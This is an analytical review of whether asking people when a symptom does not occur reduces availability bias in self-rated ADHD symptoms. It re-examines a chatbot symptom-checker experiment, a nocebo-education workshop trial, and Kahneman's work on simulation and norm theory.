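# Does asking when a symptom does not occur reduce biased judgment? Counterfactual and opposite-perspective questions as debiasing prompts

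## What the question asks and what it is meant to correct

An absence question asks a person how often, and in what circumstances, a symptom does not occur. People who have just read about a disorder tend to rate its symptoms as more frequent in their own lives than they otherwise would. Designers of symptom checkers, the online questionnaires and chatbots that people use to work out what might be wrong with them, have tried absence questions as a remedy for this error. The approach draws on older psychology research in which experimenters ask people to consider that they might be wrong, or that events might have gone otherwise, and then see whether their judgments improve.

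Suppose someone reads five social media posts by adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition whose symptoms include inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. One writer describes rereading the same page four times, and another keeps forgetting the laundry in the machine. An online questionnaire then asks the reader, "How often do you lose concentration?" The reader immediately remembers an afternoon wasted in front of a spreadsheet, then a missed turn on the way home, and ticks "often". A day earlier, the same person might have ticked "sometimes", even though their concentration has not changed.

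Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Evidence about Your Symptoms*, recreated much the same sequence in an experiment. Participants saw five simulated posts, then assessed themselves for adult ADHD. The researchers chose ADHD partly because its symptoms are common and ambiguous. Nearly everyone drifts off in meetings and so has memories that fit the posts.

### The error

To answer the questionnaire item exactly, people would need to count their lapses over weeks or months, as well as the occasions on which a lapse could have happened. Nobody keeps either count, so people fall back on a heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared such shortcuts to the way people judge distance by sight. A hill with sharp outlines looks near and a blurred one looks far. This rule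 is useful because distance does blur things, but it makes people underestimate distances on very clear days and overestimate them in haze. Such errors are biases, which are systematic departures of judgments from the truth, or from a stated standard, in a predictable direction.

The shortcut in the ADHD case is the availability heuristic, which means judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability* and explained that it usually works because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall.

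In one of their tests, people listened to a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. A separate group tried to write down the names and recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. The famous names were easier to remember, and people apparently took that ease as a sign that there were more of them. In another task, 105 of 152 people judged that most of five given consonants appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third. All five appear more often as the third, but words are easier to search for by their first letter. FORRT's *Availability* entry, part of an atlas of replications, records a successful 2016 replication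 of the letter result with about 2,900 participants.

The posts make the ADHD reader's lapses easier to recall, just as fame made some names on the list easier to recall. They don't do the same for the reader's hours of ordinary concentration. Tversky and Kahneman could tell who was wrong because they knew how many men and women were on their tape, but there is no similar count of lapses against which to check the reader's judgment.

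In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) placed the heuristic within a broader account of thinking. He adopted the terms System 1 for fast, automatic and effortless thinking, and System 2 for slow, effortful and deliberate thinking. System 2 also checks the impressions System 1 produces, but people normally check loosely, and many first impressions pass straight into their answers. On this account, the answer "often" is an unchecked first impression, and a well-chosen question might prompt the check.

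### Four prompts that are easy to confuse

Zhang and colleagues put the absence question into one of their chatbots and labelled that version "Counterfactual Thinking". The label is loose, because a counterfactual in the strict sense is a thought about how things would have been had some fact been different, and an absence question does not require one. Two other prompts from research on judgment are similar enough to add to the confusion. The four prompts would be worded roughly as follows for the ADHD reader.

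| Prompt | Wording for the ADHD reader | What an answer consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Absence question | "When do you keep your concentration, and how often does that happen?" | Remembered occasions |
| Strict counterfactual | "Suppose you had not lost concentration in yesterday's meeting. What would have been different?" | An imagined course of events |
| Consider-the-opposite prompt | "Why might you be wrong to think that you lose concentration often?" | Reasons against a present belief |
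| Consider-an-alternative prompt | "What besides ADHD could explain why you lose concentration?" | A different explanation |

The absence question asks for facts, while a counterfactual question asks what would have happened under different circumstances. If someone answers the absence question with "I read for two hours on Sunday without looking up", another person in the room could have confirmed it, but no witness could confirm how yesterday's meeting would have gone. In practice, people can confuse recalling with imagining. A reader who cannot remember a time when they concentrated well may start to imagine one ("I would be fine if the work were interesting") and report it as a memory. Still, evidence that imagining other outcomes improves judgment does not necessarily show that recalling real ones does.

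Logically, the absence question adds nothing to the original item, because anyone who knows that they lose concentration in a third of meetings also knows that they keep it in two thirds. But the two wordings may bring different memories to mind. Kahneman gives the example of "Team A beat team B" and "Team B lost to team A", which convey the same information but draw attention to different teams.

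A consider-the-opposite prompt allows a wider range of answers than an absence question. The reader might recall occasions of good concentration, as they would for an absence question, but "I have just read five posts about this" and "I slept badly all week" are equally good answers. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, describe the technique as asking, before settling on a judgment, how one would know if one were wrong. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, treat considering the opposite and considering an alternative as a single method. They suggest that it works by making people less certain and by weakening the simulation heuristic, the habit of judging an outcome likely because it is easy to imagine. Grouping the two prompts is harmless for many laboratory tasks but not for symptoms,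 where they can affect different judgments. A reader who decides that a noisy office explains the lapses has changed their mind about the cause but may still believe, perhaps correctly, that the lapses happen every day.

A trial by Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, shows how far judgments of frequency and of cause can separate. They assigned 215 healthy young adults at random to a workshop on ADHD, to the same workshop with an added lesson, or to a workshop on sleep. People who attended the plain ADHD workshop agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe I have ADHD" than the sleep group did, both straight afterwards and a week later. Yet they did not report more symptoms at the one-week follow-up. Their belief about the diagnosis had moved while their account of how often things went wrong had not, so at that point an absence question would have had no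 inflated frequency to correct. (The researchers did not measure symptoms immediately after the workshop, when an effect of fresh memories would presumably be strongest.)

The added lesson explained how negative expectations can lead healthy people to mistake normal experiences for signs of illness. It ended with a consider-an-alternative prompt, a writing exercise on what besides ADHD might explain participants' symptoms. The lesson halved the false self-diagnosis scores at first and eliminated the effect within a week, but the design cannot separate the writing's contribution from that of the ten-minute talk before it.

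### A lower score and a more accurate one

Studies of these prompts report success when people's scores fall, when people say they put in more effort, or when their judgments come closer to the truth. Debiasing is a procedure meant to reduce a bias, and it succeeds only if judgments move closer to the truth or to a stated standard. Neither lower scores nor extra effort establishes that.

An absence question can lower a reader's score without making it more accurate. Sandra and colleagues used a common six-item screening questionnaire for adult ADHD, which is scored from 0 to 24, with 14 as the cut-off for being at risk. Suppose a reader scores 15 after the posts and 12 after an absence question. If an accurate score would have been 11, the error has shrunk from 4 points to 1. If it would have been 16, the error has grown from 1 point to 4, and someone who should score above the cut-off now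 scores below it. In general, a fall from R₁ to R₂ improves accuracy only when the true value is below the midpoint, (R₁ + R₂)/2, and the two ratings alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

A control group partly helps. If researchers randomly assign people to read the ADHD posts or unrelated material, the unrelated group's average rating estimates what the ADHD group would have said without the posts. A question that brings the average back to that level has removed the average effect of the posts, which is a legitimate standard when stated. But the people who read nothing about ADHD may not have rated themselves correctly either. The average can also hide harm to individuals, since it may return to the control level because people with real difficulties have convinced themselves they don't have them. Zhang and colleagues reported lower scores and greater effort as signs that their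 chatbots worked, without an outside measure of how often participants had the symptoms.

Effort is an even weaker sign of accuracy. When Tversky and Kahneman offered to pay people for accuracy in a version of the letter task, the error did not change. Aczel and colleagues note that higher incentives sometimes make performance worse, because people who don't know their method is faulty apply it harder. Similarly, someone reading about ADHD who tries harder to remember lapses will find more of them.

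### What could serve as the truth

Losing concentration leaves no record, and others often cannot see it. The item is also vague, because "often" has no fixed number and people differ on whether a few seconds of daydreaming count. Any standard for checking the answers is therefore also an imperfect measurement.

The most direct option is to ask people at the time. In a diary, people note each evening what happened that day. In repeated sampling (ecological momentary assessment), a phone prompts them several times a day to report what they are experiencing now or have experienced since the last prompt. Sampling has an advantage over a diary that lists only lapses, because it also records times when people are concentrating normally.

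Webb, Hilt and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, review studies in which children and adults rated their symptoms higher in retrospect than they had, on average, in the moment. When people look back over a longer period, they also rely more on general beliefs about themselves, such as "I'm a worrier", and less on particular episodes. If the same holds for attention, even people who have read no posts may overrate their lapses, in which case ratings that returned to the control group's level would still be too high.

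However, people do not always remember symptoms as worse than they were. *Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life* describes a comparison by Ben-Zeev and Young of 13 depressive symptoms. Hospitalized patients remembered seven as worse than they had reported at the time and the rest as no different, while people without the illness remembered four as worse, four as milder and five about the same. A question that lowers every rating would have made only some of these remembered ratings more accurate.

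Momentary reports are also imperfect. Webb and colleagues pooled four trials of meditation apps, with 412 participants, and compared momentary reports with retrospective questionnaires as measures of rumination, the habit of dwelling on distress. The two methods agreed moderately at any one time, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.47, but the correlations for changes over the course of a trial were 0.03 and 0.20, neither distinguishable from zero. The questionnaires also showed a larger benefit from the apps, with a difference between groups of 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for momentary reports. Part of the mismatch is noise, since changes in momentary reports were measurably less reliable. Even so, a study that relies on a retrospective questionnaire alone may record an improvement that barely appears in reports made at the time.

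Other people can provide an outside view of someone's symptoms. *ADHD and associated psychopathology in older adults in a German community sample* gives correlations of 0.39 to 0.44 between people's own ratings of their ADHD symptoms and an observer's ratings, so either rating accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Self-raters and observers agreed in 92% of cases on whether clinically relevant symptoms were present, but in a community sample most of that agreement is probably about people who plainly had none. Observers can see lapses such as forgotten laundry, but they miss inner symptoms such as a wandering mind.

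In a clinical interview, a trained interviewer can ask for examples and follow up on vague answers, but still relies largely on what the person remembers. *Childhood ADHD and Its Adult Mimics* points out that diagnosing an adult requires evidence of childhood symptoms, and that this evidence usually comes from the adult's own recollection. An interview also addresses a different question, whether someone has the disorder, and a person without ADHD may still lose concentration every day.

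An imperfect standard can be enough to test an absence question if neither the posts nor the question can influence the standard. Researchers could repeatedly ask people by phone how well they are concentrating over two weeks, then show them the posts, ask a random half the absence question, and have everyone rate their concentration over those two weeks. If the question reduces bias, people who answered it should give ratings closer to their earlier reports than people who didn't. This should also hold among people who reported losing concentration often.

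## The experiment with chatbot symptom checkers

Zhang and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test so far of asking when a symptom does not occur. They first checked that reading about ADHD raises people's ratings of their own symptoms. Then they compared an ordinary questionnaire with three chatbots, one of which asked this question about each symptom. They concluded that the question reduced the bias. Their results lean toward that conclusion but are too imprecise to rule out chance, and about two thirds of the apparent benefit also appeared with a chatbot that never asked the question.

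For both experiments, the researchers recruited English-speaking adults online in the United States. They excluded anyone with diagnosed ADHD, an anxiety disorder, autism or another condition that can disturb attention.

### How the posts changed people's ratings

In the first experiment, 104 people read five posts on a simulated social media site. A control group read about unrelated conditions such as acid reflux, insomnia and low blood pressure. A second group read "neutral" posts about living with ADHD, and a third read "exaggerated" posts that overstated how common or severe it is. The researchers had collected about 50 real posts of each kind from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, then used language models to combine and paraphrase them. Participants had to answer questions about the details before they could continue, so they probably read more closely than most people do when scrolling.

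The posts labeled "neutral" are not entirely neutral. In one, the writer has just received a diagnosis at 28, declares "Suddenly, all my struggles over the years make sense!" and assures readers who feel the same that they are not alone. In an exaggerated post, the writer claims that about 70% of their white friends at university had a diagnosis, then begins to wonder about having lost and replaced their own earbuds five times this year.

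Everyone then completed the 18-item Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale, which has nine items on inattention and nine on hyperactivity and impulsiveness. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so each half runs from 0 to 36. The control group averaged 13.37 for inattention and the neutral group 18.30. The difference of 4.93 points is about the same as each person answering five of the nine inattention items one step higher.

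Zhang and colleagues give two p-values for this gap, below 0.001 in their text and 0.012 in their table. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance were involved, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.) The analysis described in the text adjusts for age, gender, education, health literacy and earlier symptoms, while the table probably gives unadjusted comparisons. The gap is significant either way, but the hyperactivity result is less certain. The neutral group scored 14.62 and the control group 12.54, with a p-value of 0.05 in the text and 0.47 in the table.

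The exaggerated group averaged 15.78 for inattention, almost exactly halfway between the other two groups' averages and not significantly different from either. Because the score was not significantly higher than the control group's, the researchers concluded that exaggerated posts did not make people overrate their symptoms. However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the posts had no effect. Exaggeration may well have weakened the effect, since readers found those posts less accurate and less trustworthy. Only 9 of 35 said the posts had influenced their answers, compared with 24 of 35 in the neutral group.

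Participants' comments suggest that ease of recall explains only part of the posts' influence. One person in the neutral group said the posts were fresh in their mind, so they thought more about times when they had lost attention at work. This is roughly the availability heuristic that Tversky and Kahneman described. Another recognized symptoms from the posts in the questionnaire and "made sure to mark those higher", which sounds more like a decision to identify with the writers. Of the 24 people who said the posts had influenced them, 8 mainly mentioned the resemblance to their own lives, and 6 mainly mentioned that the posts had made similar experiences stand out. Asking when a symptom does not occur might help someone who is thinking mostly of recent lapses, but its effect on someone who has started to identify with the writers is harder to predict.

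### Four ways of asking about the same symptoms

The second experiment tested the remedies on another 100 people. They rated their symptoms on the same 18-item scale, read the five neutral posts, and then rated themselves again using one of four methods, with 25 people per method.

One group filled in a static questionnaire on a web page. The other three talked to chatbots built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The plain chatbot asked about symptoms like a doctor, with greetings and some encouragement. The evidence chatbot did the same, but when someone reported a symptom without giving a specific example, it kept asking about the circumstances and details until it had one. The absence chatbot was also based on the plain one, but when someone reported ever having had a symptom, it asked them to consider "the frequency and circumstances in which a symptom does not occur". The researchers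 took this idea partly from a chapter by Kahneman on counterfactual thinking.

After the second rating, participants answered seven questions about how much the posts had influenced their self-assessment and two about how much mental effort the assessment had taken.

| Method | Inattention before posts | Inattention after posts | Change | Influence of posts | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
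| Questionnaire | 13.40 | 15.60 | +2.20 | 30.40 | 6.80 |
| Plain chatbot | 12.12 | 13.08 | +0.96 | 22.88 | 8.00 |
| Evidence chatbot | 14.56 | 15.32 | +0.76 | 17.80 | 9.20 |
| Absence chatbot | 15.12 | 15.44 | +0.32 | 21.32 | 9.56 |

Inattention scores rose significantly with the questionnaire (p = 0.003) and the plain chatbot (p = 0.012), but not with the evidence chatbot (p = 0.31) or the absence chatbot (p = 0.72). The researchers concluded from this pattern that both added questions had addressed the overestimation. Hyperactivity scores did not change significantly in any group, so that half of the scale showed no clear error for the questions to correct.

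The researchers did compare the groups on the other two measures. People who used the absence chatbot reported less influence from the posts than people who used the questionnaire (p = 0.037) and more mental effort (p = 0.007). The evidence chatbot gave similar results. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the plain one in effort. Some extra effort is unsurprising, because the absence chatbot asked a further question about each of the up to 18 symptoms a person could report.

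### Comparing the changes directly

A significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another do not show that the groups differ, because significance depends on how much the changes vary within a group as well as on their average size. The plain chatbot's users rose by an average of 0.96 points, only slightly more than the evidence chatbot's users, who rose by 0.76. The plain chatbot's result was significant because its users all changed by similar amounts. If their changes had varied as much as those of the absence chatbot's users, the same average rise would have been far from significant.

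Zhang and colleagues tested the change in each group separately. Whether the absence question worked better than the questionnaire depends on the difference between those changes. The calculations below, which are not theirs, estimate that difference from their published figures.

The starting point is the t value they give for each group, which is the average change divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the individual changes divided by the square root of the number of people. With 25 people per group, this means

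standard deviation of changes = 5 × average change / t.

For the questionnaire, t was 3.29, so the standard deviation is 5 × 2.20 / 3.29 = 3.34. For the absence chatbot, t was 0.37, so the standard deviation is 5 × 0.32 / 0.37 = 4.32. The same calculation gives 1.76 for the plain chatbot and 3.62 for the evidence chatbot.

The questionnaire group rose by 2.20 − 0.32 = 1.88 points more than the absence group. The standard error of that difference is √(3.34²/25 + 4.32²/25) = 1.09, so t is 1.88 / 1.09, or about 1.7. The difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.09), since t would have to reach about 2.0 for groups of this size.

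| Comparison | Difference in rise | Standard error | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire minus absence chatbot | 1.88 | 1.09 | 1.7 | −0.3 to 4.1 |
| Questionnaire minus evidence chatbot | 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Questionnaire minus plain chatbot | 1.24 | 0.76 | 1.6 | −0.3 to 2.8 |
| Plain chatbot minus absence chatbot | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.7 | −1.3 to 2.5 |

None of these differences is significant, and neither is a single test of all four groups together. The interval in the top row includes both no benefit and a benefit of four points, which would be large.

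The bottom row matters most for the absence question, because the plain chatbot and the absence chatbot were meant to differ only in whether they asked it. The absence chatbot's estimated advantage is 0.64 points on a 36-point scale, which is smaller than the standard error. Replacing the questionnaire with the plain chatbot accounts for the other 1.24 points of the 1.88-point difference between the questionnaire and the absence chatbot. The average of the three chatbots differs from the questionnaire by 1.52 points (t just under 2, p about 0.06). Nobody planned that comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that if anything kept the ratings down, it was having a conversation more than any particular question.

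The groups' different starting scores also make the result harder to interpret. The absence group started at 15.12 and the questionnaire group at 13.40, but after the posts their averages were practically the same, at 15.44 and 15.60. The absence group's rise was smaller because it had started higher. Random assignment often produces gaps like this in small groups, and a group that starts high by luck tends to score closer to the average when measured again. The usual remedy is to compare final scores after adjusting for starting scores. A rough adjustment using the published figures puts the absence question's advantage at about 1.7 points, which is still not significant.

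Individual changes among people who used the absence chatbot varied widely in both directions, with a standard deviation of 4.32. If these changes followed a normal curve, about a third of these people rose by more than 2.2 points, the average rise with the questionnaire, while others fell enough to cancel this out.

One way to judge a method is by how close it keeps people to the ratings they gave before the posts. The typical distance between a person's two ratings, measured as a root mean square so that rises and falls count alike, was about 4.2 points with the absence chatbot, 3.9 with the questionnaire, 3.6 with the evidence chatbot and 2.0 with the plain chatbot. By this measure, the absence question did no better than the questionnaire and clearly worse than the plain chatbot. Part of the scatter may be noise, but the conversational format alone does not explain it, because the plain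 chatbot's users also answered in conversation. The absence question may have lowered some people's ratings and raised others'.

A larger trial could settle the matter. With this much variation, it would need about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.88-point advantage over the questionnaire, and about 420 per group for the same chance of detecting a 0.64-point advantage over the plain chatbot. Zhang and colleagues planned for 24 per group because they assumed a medium-sized effect, but a comparison of four groups needs about 45 in each to detect an effect that is "medium" by the conventional definition.

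### Other things that could have moved the scores

All 100 people in the chatbot experiment read posts about ADHD, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the questionnaire group's 2.20-point rise came from the posts. Some of it could have come from answering twice or from changes in wording, since the researchers rephrased parts of the scale for the second rating to suit a conversation and avoid repetition. The posts are the most likely cause, because the same posts produced a large gap in the first experiment. But if they caused only half of the rise, a perfect remedy would have left a rise of 1.1 points, and a chatbot that reduced the rise to 0.32 points would have overcorrected.

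Answering twice could also have hidden some of the bias. In the first experiment, the researchers used a different scale before the posts so that people would not guess the purpose or remember their answers. In the second, they used the same scale before and after. Someone who remembers choosing "sometimes" a few minutes earlier may choose it again to be consistent. This may help explain why the neutral posts were associated with a gap of almost 5 points in the first experiment but a rise of only 2.2 in the second.

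It also makes demand effects more likely, where participants work out what researchers hope to find and, knowingly or not, respond accordingly. A person who has rated their symptoms, read five posts about them and then used a chatbot that keeps asking when they don't have those symptoms could easily conclude that they are supposed to resist the posts. The static questionnaire contained no such hint. Participants were asked immediately afterwards how much the posts had influenced them, so that measure is especially vulnerable to demand effects.

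The influence scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers adapted the seven questions from a scale that measures how much people reflect on their own thoughts and how well they understand them. In the first experiment, people who had read nothing about ADHD still averaged 19.71, even though only 3 of 34 said the posts had affected their answers. A score of about 20 therefore seems to mean little or no influence, and all three chatbot groups scored fairly close to that, which is encouraging for chatbots in general. But the questionnaire group's 30.40 looks unusually high, since people in the first experiment who read the same posts and also filled in a questionnaire averaged 25.79. Compared with that figure, the absence chatbot's advantage would be about half as large.

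Two practical details could also have affected the results. The chatbots' users described their experiences in words, and a phrase like "now and then" may be converted to a different number from the one the same person would have ticked. Also, 32 of the 132 people who started the experiment dropped out or failed an attention check. If the slower chatbots drove away the least patient people, who might also be the least attentive, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

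Thirteen of the 25 people who used the chatbot with the absence question said it had changed how they thought about their symptoms. Five of the 13 said they had reflected more deeply, but only two mentioned thinking of specific examples. This fits poorly with the theory that the question works by bringing forgotten occasions to mind. One person said it had made them think about which difficulties in life "are not symptoms of ADHD", and the researchers noticed several similar remarks. People who think this way may lower their ratings because they have become stricter about what counts as a symptom, without remembering anything new.

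Six of the 75 chatbot users had complaints, mostly about slowness. One person who used the absence chatbot was annoyed that it asked the same things as the questionnaire but took ten times as long. Others liked the conversation, and eleven people across the three groups said it felt like talking to a real person. Some of them added that this made them more willing to open up.

The study shows that reading ordinary first-person posts about ADHD can immediately raise people's ratings of their own inattention by enough to matter. It also shows that a chatbot can ask an absence question at the right moments in a natural conversation. People who answered this question reported more effort and less influence from the posts than people who ticked boxes. The estimated effect on symptom ratings favors the absence question over both the questionnaire and the plain chatbot, and the data are compatible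 with a worthwhile benefit. The study had no outside measure of symptoms, so it cannot show whether anyone's ratings became more accurate.

### Other attempts to prevent false self-diagnosis

Nobody appears to have replicated the chatbot comparison. The most similar study is the workshop trial by Sandra and colleagues, which added a lesson on the nocebo effect, the tendency of people who expect harm to notice or develop symptoms. Part of that lesson came before the ADHD material, to protect people from its influence, whereas the absence question comes afterwards, while people are rating themselves.

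The trial has several features that the chatbot experiment lacks. It had 64 to 78 people per group, and the sleep group heard nothing about ADHD. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and followed people for a week. They also told participants that the study was about the quality of health workshops, and only 12 became suspicious.

Before the workshops, 26% to 29% of each group rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" 3 or more out of 5. Immediately afterwards, the share rose to 58% in the plain ADHD group and 41% in the group with the added lesson, and was 27% in the sleep group. A week later, the figures were 52%, 35% and 30%, respectively.

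Compared with the sleep workshop, the plain workshop raised belief by 0.80 standardized units immediately and 0.50 after a week. With the added lesson, the increases were 0.45 and 0.16. The lesson therefore reduced the increase by about 0.35 at both times, roughly three times the standard error that can be estimated from the published intervals. So this remedy, unlike the absence question, passes the direct comparison. That ratio is probably a little too high, because people attended in 31 group sessions and those in the same session may have influenced one another.

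The claim that the lesson eliminated false self-diagnosis within a week is less well supported. It rests on the figure of 0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. When the researchers filled in estimates for people who had dropped out, the figure rose to 0.26 and was significant. The lesson clearly reduced the effect, but some of it may have remained.

The comparison may also overstate the lesson's benefit. In the plain ADHD workshop, participants wrote about whether they related to the symptoms and whether these might mean that they had ADHD. That exercise itself encouraged self-diagnosis, and the version with the lesson kept only some of its questions. A few of the "false" self-diagnoses may also have been correct. The researchers excluded people who scored 18 or more on the screening questionnaire but admitted those who scored between 14 and 17, which is above the usual cut-off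 for being at risk, and nobody had a clinical interview.

The two studies differ most on symptoms. Zhang and colleagues found higher ratings of inattention within minutes of reading, while Sandra and colleagues found no overall rise in symptoms a week after the workshop. Sandra and colleagues did find a small difference between the ADHD and sleep groups on the inattention items alone (a standardized 0.22), which they describe as a reduction and attribute to gaps that existed at the start. Timing may explain the disagreement, since any effect of fresh memories could have faded within the week. The material also differed, and five personal stories contain more incidents to recognize than a lecture with statistics and a single video.

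Sandra and colleagues review earlier experiments that also found changes in belief without changes in symptoms. Hasan, Foster and Cho (2023) found that online messages presenting anxiety disorders as normal made healthy people more likely to diagnose themselves with one, but did not make them more anxious. Jones and McNally (2021) found that people who had learned a broad definition of trauma were more likely to call a mildly distressing experience traumatic, again without becoming more anxious. Results for sham disorders are mixed. People who learned about "food addiction" sometimes concluded that they had it but reported no symptoms, while people who learned about sensitivity to electromagnetic fields reported some symptoms.

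An absence question may help some people more than others. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*, a review of experiments in this area, concludes that the effects of awareness material can depend on a person's existing symptoms, their suggestibility and how stable their view of themselves is. Sandra and colleagues tested whether their results depended on how clearly people understood themselves or how much they feared the sensations of anxiety, and found that neither made a difference. However, their participants were healthy students, so there was less variation to detect.

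Some evidence from cancer care suggests that teaching people about expectations can change their symptom ratings as well as their beliefs. In *Preventing adverse events of chemotherapy for gastrointestinal cancer*, researchers randomly assigned 100 outpatients starting chemotherapy to a lesson about the nocebo effect or a control session with similar attention. Twelve weeks after the first course, patients who had received the lesson rated their side effects as 0.48 standard deviations less intense than the control group did. The difference was clearer for complaints not specific to chemotherapy (0.44), which are the easiest to blame on a drug by mistake, than for drug-specific side effects (0.37, not significant). The lesson group's ratings may have been lower because patients felt better or because they were less inclined to report what they felt, and unreported side effects of chemotherapy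 can go untreated.

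## What Kahneman's theory says about imagined alternatives

When Zhang and colleagues designed the absence chatbot, they assumed that counterfactuals make people think from several perspectives and so "disrupt heuristic thinking". They credited this idea to a 2022 article by James Johnson on nuclear risk and to Kahneman's chapter "Varieties of Counterfactual Thinking", first published in 1995. But Kahneman's best-known work on counterfactuals treats imagining alternatives as itself a heuristic, with typical errors. His later idea that people judge by whatever evidence is in their minds supports the absence question better, and it doesn't depend on counterfactuals.

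### Imagining as a shortcut

Tversky and Kahneman's original paper on availability covered both how people recall instances and how they construct examples or scenarios. Researchers then mostly studied recall, but Kahneman and Tversky (1981) took up construction in *The Simulation Heuristic*. They suggested that people answer many questions about the future, or about what might have been, by running something like a simulation. For example, someone who wonders whether two friends will get along imagines how their first meeting would go. The person then judges how likely the meeting is to go well or badly by how easily they can imagine each outcome.

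In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time. Mr. Tees's flight was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Of the students who read the story, 96% said that Mr. Tees would be more upset. Both men missed their flights and both had expected to, so disappointment cannot explain the difference. Kahneman and Tversky argued that the difference arises because saving five minutes is easier to imagine than saving thirty.

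They used another story to study which alternatives people find easy to imagine. Mr. Jones is driving home when a teenager on drugs drives a truck through a red light and kills him. In one version, Mr. Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route, and in the other, he took his usual route but left early. Students completed the family's thought, "If only...". When the route was unusual, 33 students imagined a different route and 2 imagined a different departure time. When the time was unusual, 16 imagined a different time and 8 imagined a different route.

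Kahneman and Tversky compared imagining alternatives to cross-country skiing. Replacing something unusual with something normal is easy, like going downhill, while adding an unlikely event is hard, like going uphill. No student wrote that Mr. Jones could have reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. Only about a quarter removed the teenager from the scene. People also tend to change whatever they are paying attention to. In a further version with more detail about the teenager, 68% of students who answered for the teenager's relatives removed him, compared with 28% of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives.

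How easily people imagine an outcome therefore depends partly on what was unusual and on where their attention is, and neither is a good guide to probability. Kahneman and Tversky expected "large and systematic errors" as a result, although they had little research to draw on. They predicted that people would overestimate the probability of an outcome if they could think of one plausible story leading to it, and underestimate the probability of outcomes that could come about in many ways that are each unlikely. For example, a plan with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only about a 35% chance of succeeding (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), but it seems safer because each step is easy to imagine going well.

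Suppose a chatbot asks the ADHD reader to imagine not having lost concentration in yesterday's meeting. The reader had slept badly, so "If I had slept, I would have followed every word" comes easily to mind. But that thought is weak evidence of how often the reader follows meetings after a good night. The prompt counters one shortcut, judging by how easily lapses come to mind, with another, judging by how easily the reader can imagine not having them. The two errors might cancel out, or the new one might be larger.

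Imagining an alternative can also strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. Roese and Morrison (2009), in *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking*, explain that psychologists generally think counterfactuals dramatize causes that people already find plausible. A reader who already suspects ADHD may think, "If I didn't have ADHD, I would have finished that report by noon", and become surer of the diagnosis. Roese and Morrison link counterfactual thinking to overconfidence about how predictable past events were, and to blaming victims, such as a man attacked on a walk he could easily have skipped. They also describe how it can help people prepare. A student who realizes that more study would have meant passing an exam may study more next time, but this does not require an accurate estimate of how often anything happens.

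### How an event brings its own alternatives to mind

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) developed these ideas into a general account of what seems normal. They proposed that people often judge an event without any prior expectation. The event reminds them of similar events and leads them to imagine alternatives, and they compare the event with both. For example, if one restaurant guest winces on tasting the soup, a second guest stifling a cry seems unsurprising, even to an observer who had not predicted it.

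Unusual features are the easiest to imagine differently, as in the story of Mr. Jones, and this affects people's feelings and their sense of justice. In one experiment, participants recommended over $100,000 more in compensation for a man shot during a robbery at a store he rarely used than for a man with the same injury at his regular store. Participants considered the two shootings equally improbable, so the ease of imagining an alternative had changed their view of what was fair but not of what was likely. A later study, *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), replicated the classic comparisons between exceptional and routine behavior with 684 participants, using plans registered in advance.

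Those findings mostly concern regret and sympathy for characters in stories, which are very different from counting one's own lapses. *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* suggests that Kahneman and Tversky's research persuaded readers partly because its problems were easy to imagine, so its success may owe something to the simulation heuristic.

Norm theory's account of how people control what comes to mind does give a good reason to ask when a symptom is absent. Kahneman and Miller argued that naming a category largely restricts what people think of to members of that category. "How often do you lose concentration?" should therefore bring up lapses, while "When do you keep it?" should remind people of times when they concentrated well. They also suggested that people can deliberately add items to a comparison but struggle to exclude items that are already active. In an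 experiment by Parducci that they cite, people judging a series of stimuli adjusted quickly when told that the range would widen, but hardly at all when told that it would narrow. If memories behave similarly, telling the reader to ignore the posts should do little, while asking them to recall hours of good concentration could help.

However, adding memories of good concentration does not necessarily make lapses seem less normal. Kahneman and Miller measured how normal something seems by dividing its availability by that of the most available alternative:

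normality of x = availability of x / highest availability.

Suppose that, for the ADHD reader, lapses have an availability of 8 and periods of good concentration have an availability of 3. Lapses then have a normality of 8/8 = 1, and good concentration has a normality of 3/8, or about 0.38. If an absence question raises the availability of good concentration to 7, its normality rises to 7/8, or about 0.88, but the normality of lapses stays at 1. However, lapses' share of the total availability falls from 8/11 (73%) to 8/15 (53%). So the question should lower the reader's rating if the reader judges by share, but perhaps not if the reader judges by how normal a lapse feels.

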